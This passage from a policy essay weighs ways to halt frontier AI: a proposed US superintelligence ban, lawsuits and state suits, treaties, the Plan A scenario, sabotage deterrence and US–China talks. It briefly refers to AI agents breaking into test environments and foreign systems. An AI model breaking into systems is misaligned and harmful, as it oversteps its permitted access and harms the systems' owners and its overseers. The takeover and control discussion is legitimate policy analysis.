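Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, defined as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, meaning forced dissolution (MeriTalk, *Sen.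 Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). These penalties are as large as the payoffs described earlier require, and they would apply to every company at once.

The bill's reach is also its main fault. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. On that reading, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use as well as more capable ones, and it might stop safety researchers from keeping such a model to study.

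Some opponents share the fear of AI but distrust the remedy. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that advanced AI could evade human control but warns that a Cabinet-level regulator would be open to political pressure because it would decide which systems may proceed. The June order lends some support to that warning. An independent commission whose members the president couldn't easily dismiss might reduce the problem, though the Supreme Court has been reluctant to protect such bodies from presidents.

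When Republicans controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill faced long odds. Democrats won control in November, but Trump can still block any bill that lacks two-thirds support in both chambers. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. He would first have to define the term, which the larger bill uses once without a definition. Whether a company had to stop would depend on where the definition drew the line between an AI that helps researchers and one that replaces them.

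### Asking a judge for a halt

Four nonprofits have tried to get around Congress by going to court. On 12 November, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that they want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each defendant's best current model. Such an injunction would nearly meet the definition of a halt, and it would stop all five major American developers together.

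The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering computer systems, and they quote the companies' leaders on the risk of catastrophe. A California statute helps them by barring a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. To show that they were harmed themselves, they say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

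It would still be a remarkable order for one trial judge to make. Past break-ins by AI agents might justify an order to secure test environments, but the plaintiffs want to stop an entire line of research because of harm that mostly hasn't happened. The judge would also have to supervise five companies' research and decide what counts as "more capable", which the industry itself has not agreed on. The companies would certainly appeal. The suit may be more useful for what it forces them to disclose, if it gets that far.

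State governments are suing too, but each case concerns OpenAI alone. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the motion was still pending in November. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI responded to Florida that rules should cover the whole industry, "not just one company". That position serves OpenAI's interests, but it is right for a halt, which should apply to all developers.

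### Whether a company could leave

A company that lost in Congress or in court could try to continue abroad. It would need a data centre there, and building one would take at least about four months. Renting would be quicker if enough chips were available, but the American government can also restrict chip exports.

A company moving abroad would also have to take its model weights with it. Export law is strongest here, because sending a file of weights overseas is much more like an ordinary export than sending a chatbot's answer is. The Trump administration dropped an earlier rule that would have controlled weights, so officials would need a new rule or another letter like the one in June, which took them only an afternoon to send. Researchers would be harder to hold back, since they can move and start again with what they remember.

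Relocation is thus a minor threat to a six-month halt but a serious one to a halt of several years. How serious would depend on whether a country with enough chips and electricity was willing to take the company in.

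## When a country refuses: treaties, pressure and the case for a central authority

A company can escape a national halt by moving abroad only if another country allows it to continue, and that country's own developers will probably be continuing too. Neither American nor Chinese law binds laboratories in the other country, and no government has authority over both countries in the way that the US government has authority over Anthropic and OpenAI.

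Many people conclude that a worldwide halt is hopeless because it fails if any one capable state builds the next increment, and they expect some state to build it unless compelled not to. They argue that only a central authority, meaning a body able to compel every relevant developer to stop, could compel a state. A halt would therefore need either the free agreement of every capable state or a world government. Since no world government exists, a single refusal would make the halt fail.

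### Where the argument holds and where it breaks

A short halt doesn't need to cover every country, because a state that is three years behind can't spoil a halt of one year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause. They conclude that a halt must cover every country. That follows for the decades-long halt they have in mind, but the United States and China might be enough for a halt of one year.

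The claim that some state will go ahead unless compelled depends on what governments want. It is true if even one capable state prefers to proceed whatever the others do, either because its leaders see no danger or because they care about winning above all else. Some American officials talk as if winning matters most. Trump has said "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". But if the American and Chinese governments are in a stag hunt, each would rather stop as long as the other does. Each then needs proof that the other has stopped, which inspectors can provide without having the power to govern either country.

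The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that sorts races between a leader and a laggard into four cases. The cases depend on how far the laggard trails, how large the winner's advantage would be, how much harm losing control of AI would do, and how doubtful it is that the prize exists.

| Case | What happens | Does it take compulsion to stop the race? |
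|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | No |
| Trust | Both would rather pause, but each fears the other will carry on | No, if each can check the other |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard sprints | Yes, for the laggard |
| Preemption | Both race | Yes, for both |

The last column is an inference from the descriptions. The newspaper reads Amodei's September essay as assuming Subversion, because he wants to keep advanced chips from China. In the model, though, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply doesn't end it. That is a good reason to put more effort into persuading Beijing. Chip controls can still help, because they affect how fast a laggard can sprint, whatever it wants. Gan finds that a follower takes longer to catch up if the leader can reduce either the follower's own research or what the follower learns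 from the leader.

A coalition that controls something every developer needs can stop a state without ruling it, which weakens the claim that only a central authority can compel a state. The United States, its allies and China control nearly all production of advanced AI chips, so if they acted together, hardly any other country could train a frontier model against their wishes. China is the only country with enough industry of its own to hold out.

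A world government wouldn't solve the hardest case, in which the United States or China refuses to halt. The nearest thing to one is the United Nations Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto such measures. Nobody could compel either country without being ready to fight a nuclear power. A central authority could govern the two only if both consented, and two governments able to agree on that could presumably agree on a halt. The authority might then make that agreement harder to leave.

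### A halt without enforcement: nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961

In 1958 the three nuclear powers stopped testing with no treaty and no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced in March that it would stop if the others did. The United States and Britain tested all summer, then offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty were to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November. President Eisenhower said this released him from his offer but that he would hold to it for the time being. None of the three exploded another bomb for almost 34 months.

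The arrangement survived several setbacks. Eisenhower let his formal promise lapse at the end of 1959, saying that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Geneva talks stalled over inspections. The Americans wanted about 20 visits a year to investigate suspicious tremors on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three.

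On 30 August 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and more than 50 by early November, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. A series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating. The Americans, who had prepared less, began small underground tests in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

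States can evidently stop without anyone forcing them, as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did when they suspended nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961. The moratorium lasted about as long as it suited all three, and each could detect large explosions from a distance. The French tests didn't end it by themselves, probably because France was so far behind. All three powers had also just finished a round of tests, so they gave up little at first by stopping.

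An AI halt would have the same weakness. A government could follow every rule about training while gathering chips, data and code for a run that would begin the day it withdrew. Permitted research can also be hard to separate from forbidden research. During the moratorium, American scientists at Los Alamos carried out about 35 experiments with real bomb materials, keeping the nuclear yield so small that their government didn't count them as explosions.

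The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. As The New Indian Express notes, it didn't cover underground tests, which the parties couldn't reliably detect from a distance, and all three powers continued them. By analogy, governments would most easily agree to ban giant training runs while leaving research unrestricted.

### Treaties that states could refuse

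Amodei's plan is the most voluntary of the current ones. It sets out four levels of agreement between governments, from a ban on uses such as making biological weapons to a full pause. The lower levels would require little, since states already have a treaty against biological weapons and few governments want terrorists to have them. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement between the two countries, and recommends limiting any deal to the gravest risks so that it can't be used to justify sweeping regulation.

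Governments might learn to trust each other's tests and reports that way, but developers could go on building more capable models under either of the two lower levels. The third level, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, is the first that would restrain developers, and it requires a measurement that no outsider can yet make. Amodei wants chip controls whether or not a state signs, so threatening to keep them gives a state that refuses no new reason to sign, but offering to loosen them in exchange for a verified slowdown might.

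Under a conditional treaty, governments agree in principle to a halt before anyone has decided that one is necessary. The Existential Risk Observatory has proposed one called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would place any project above a set amount of training compute under close oversight, including audits of the model and of the developer's security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. Ideally the treaty would cover military and state projects as well as companies.

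A government that doubts the danger can sign such a treaty believing that the institutes will never order a pause. This is the treaty's main attraction and also its main weakness, because the disagreement will return if the institutes do order one. Each institute answers to a government, and it is hard to imagine an American institute stopping an American company on Chinese evidence. The Observatory says the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, so the proposal offers no way around a refusal by either.

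In a commentary, Fudan University also interprets Anthropic's June offer of a conditional pause as implying that both countries are essential. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the same offer an extremely complex process of arms control. The process would be extremely complex, although a first agreement between two governments would be simpler than one among several laboratories in several countries.

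### A draft treaty with teeth

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, have described in the most detail what a compulsory halt would involve. Under their plan, the United States and China would found a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Other countries would join over time, and those with a lot of power or special influence over AI development might get seats on the council. The council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly. The agreement would start with confidence-building measures and reach its full form in stages.

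In that full form, the agreement would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the frontier of its time, used about four times that limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

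The draft's most controversial part is that it also bans research that would make general models more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after the second. After three years, even a single chip would exceed the limit, and governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues consider that undesirable even if it were possible, so they would rather restrict the few thousand or tens of thousands of people who can do the research.

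The coalition would first offer states outside the agreement security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined. It would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to those that stayed out, then turn to diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If a state still pursued superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress every other potential developer.

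This seems right about third countries, given who makes the chips. But it assumes two governments that are both very worried about superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither was worried enough in mid-2025. They also judged the plan technically sufficient only if governments adopted it at once. They warned that once anyone had trained a model that could substantially automate AI research, a halt would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need those more invasive controls from the start.

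### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario, called Plan A, aims for slower progress first and a pause later, and the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes the group's call for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to advance slowly and safely.

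Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could still make the deal. They would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because the few companies and factories that make them are in the two countries or in places that depend on those countries. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and power use, and the project expects this to find 98.5% of them. All the chips would go to licensed data centres that the other side could audit, using monitoring technology that would take a year or two to develop.

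Once the two sides could see what each other was doing, they would set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. Existing companies would keep training and selling models below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop at about the level of the best human experts, and those models would work for the next several years on making superintelligence safe. Other countries would have no real vote, but would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

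China would have a selfish reason to agree, because it is behind and a tie would be an improvement. The United States would have to give up its lead, and the scenario simply assumes a president with the unusual foresight to do so.

Plan A sets a time limit on itself because agreements between rivals tend not to last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Hidden chips are another reason for the limit. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, but that figure depends heavily on how fast a secret project could improve its methods. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, those chips could do after just under four years what all of the country's chips could do at the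 start. A small group in hiding would probably progress more slowly, but the range of possible timelines is wide enough to matter for a ten-year plan.

### A coalition of democracies

Another way to deal with a refusal is to stay so far ahead of the refusing country that its refusal doesn't matter. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they hold a substantial advantage in computing power, which they mainly need to avoid wasting. On this view, democracies would coordinate among themselves, slow down by no more than their lead allows, and negotiate with China from a position of strength.

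A halt longer than the coalition's lead would need either chip controls far more effective than those of 2026 or China's agreement, and the controls make that agreement harder to get. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that if frontier AI is as risky as Amodei believes, governance can't be limited to one bloc. It proposes that the UN General Assembly work out how to verify limits before the next major leap in capability, and that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks have a central role in setting standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

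The legitimacy argument for acting through the UN General Assembly is sound, particularly for countries that would bear the risks of AI without building any. But General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and a vote of 190 to two for a halt might not delay the next advance in AI at all if the two were the United States and China.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher substitute for a world government. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by using spies and hackers to covertly ruin a training run, then attack power stations or the data centres themselves. Hendrycks,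 Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already more or less in this position, because none of them would let another gain that kind of advantage unopposed.

The proposal doesn't require a treaty or trust. It could restrain even a government that thinks AI is safe, because a rival has reason to fear a perfectly obedient superintelligence that someone else controls.

Whether the threat would deter depends on what the target stands to lose. Take again the developer that gets 1.00 by carrying on while its rival halts and 0.90 by halting too, and suppose that it is a state. If sabotage only returns it to a joint halt, the state loses nothing by trying, and even sabotage that works nine times in ten won't discourage it. Suppose that sabotage works with probability q and costs the state a further c. The threat then deters if

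$$q\times(0.10+c)>0.10$$

Sabotage has to work more than half the time if c is 0.10, but one time in five is enough if c is 0.40. So a credible threat has to include something worse than a spoiled training run, and that makes the threat dangerous to carry out.

The threat also needs a threshold that both sides can recognise. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for AI dominance looks much like an ordinary product launch until late in the process. A nervous government could strike too early, and a complacent one might wait until the model had finished training and copies existed elsewhere. Fear of sabotage would encourage states to hide or scatter their data centres, which would make verification harder. Research is also far harder to interrupt by sabotage than a training run.

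States could agree on a milder form of the same threat. Carlsmith mentions that they could build data centres that are easy to attack if cooperation breaks down. Finke describes proposals in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding them. They could then respond to cheating without bombing anything, and each state would know exactly what it risked by cheating. These proposals need hardware that the parties don't yet have, so Finke assumes they would comply mostly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, which is uncertain.

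### One project for everybody

The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would come closest to a central authority. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced development and share the benefits. Member governments would not be racing anyone, and the project could stop whenever its staff found a problem.

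In 1946 the United States proposed a central authority for nuclear energy. Under the Baruch Plan, this authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Americans would have given up their bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first and wouldn't give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb less than three years later.

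A joint AI project would raise the same dispute about who goes first. American companies would have to hand over their best models, or China would have to open its laboratories, before knowing the other side would follow. Scientists from every member country would also learn the best methods and could take them home if the project broke up, which could leave the world with more capable rivals than before. Scher and colleagues don't think a joint project is safe to start now, because nobody knows how to align superintelligence, whoever is in charge. They do include a cautious, globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending their halt, and it seems sensible to halt first and consider a joint project later.

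### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

All of these plans depend on the United States and China, whose governments have only begun to talk. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* portrays Trump and Xi Jinping as the holders of two keys, with Altman hinting to Trump that a deal could win him the Nobel Peace Prize. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to define the most urgent safety concerns and look for ways to share research.

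When Trump received Xi in Washington late that month, neither leader publicly proposed a slowdown. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China's position was the same. Xi said AI must always stay under human control, which is not necessarily the same position.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the written result of talks between Trump and Xi. Its passage on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but does not limit what either country may build.

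The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account again stressed human control. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

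| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | White House fact sheet, September |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September |
| AI always under human control | Xi's remarks in September and China's account in November |
| Some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks in November |
| People always involved in military decisions | Bessent's remarks in November |

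The incident channel is the most useful of these for a halt. If agents like those at OpenAI broke into Chinese systems, Beijing could learn within hours that nobody had ordered an attack. The two governments could later use the same channel to report that a model had failed a test. Allowing inspectors into each other's data centres would still be a much bigger step.

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to lead the rest of that work. Trump has already rejected global control of AI, and a framework without the United States would be another agreement among countries that mostly don't build frontier models.

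### Too much power for the enforcer

Whoever can stop every AI project on Earth has a great deal of power and might use it for other purposes. This is one of Carlsmith's two main worries about international restraint. He doubts that a global body with a state's monopoly on force would be desirable, even if it made AI much safer. Even under a weaker authority, inspectors who track researchers could also track dissidents, and a council of two governments could declare a third country's models dangerous to protect their own companies.

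Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people could control the most powerful technology ever made. A halt would prevent this for as long as it lasted. They suggest limiting the risk of abuse by defining the authority's powers narrowly, making its work transparent and requiring several countries to agree before it acts.

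Their comparison is persuasive if the alternative to a halt is superintelligence in private hands, but much less so if AI progress would have levelled off anyway. It also favours some designs over others. An authority that can only forbid training leaves existing armies, courts and companies in place. A joint project that owns the only advanced AI could overpower its own members, so it would need much stronger safeguards. Plan A starts cautiously but later goes further in this direction. Around 2040, once people are confident that AI systems are fully aligned, governments give those systems the final say over nuclear weapons.

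### War over a data centre

A treaty that relies on force could start the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium.

Whether it is reasonable to risk war over a rival's data centre depends almost entirely on how dangerous one thinks the data centre is. A government that accepted Carlsmith's illustrative risks of extinction, 60% if a rival wins the race and 10% if neither side rushes, could rationally accept a considerable risk of war to stop the rival. A government that put those risks at 5% and 3% could not, and it would see a neighbour that threatened war as the greater danger.

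Force also has a poor record of changing what governments want. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded a secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Against the United States or China, an attack could lead to nuclear war. Military enforcement is therefore a plausible last resort only against weaker countries, and those countries can't build frontier models without chips that the coalition could refuse to sell them.

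### Amodei's case against stopping, and the case for stopping now

Amodei believes that a pause is both infeasible and undesirable, and his fear of authoritarian states contributes to both views. If the democracies stopped and China did not, the first superintelligence could belong to a government that uses AI to watch its own people. Carlsmith, who supports building the ability to slow down, also worries that a badly designed halt could help such governments gain ground. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead under the halt they propose.

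One result from Gan's model is awkward for Amodei's own programme. While the follower keeps racing, a cap on monthly risk in the leading country lowers that country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. A delay before companies may use new models for research has the same effect, and it is close to the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose. Both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end of the race, which lets the follower catch up when models are most capable. The numbers come from an invented scenario, but the mechanism is plausible, so domestic rules may need a foreign agreement to be worth having.

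In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a response to Amodei written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, for which he would accept either Plan A or the draft by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

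Lifland and Amodei differ most over how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and he hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead could provide. He estimates that even requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to work on its successor would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

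Amodei's position is closer to Lifland's than it looks. A year or two is also longer than the American lead, which Finke puts at about seven months, so Amodei too needs either an agreement with Beijing or much more effective export controls.

The stronger objection to Lifland's plan is that negotiations could take too long. The talks that opened in Geneva in 1958 took almost five years to produce a partial ban on nuclear tests. In Gan's model, a leader that stops alone has 12 months before the follower catches up, and it would want to restart before then. An American pause could therefore start negotiations, but it couldn't last until they ended unless China paused too. Lifland's plan addresses this by allowing the United States to resume, but China would know that and could decide to wait.
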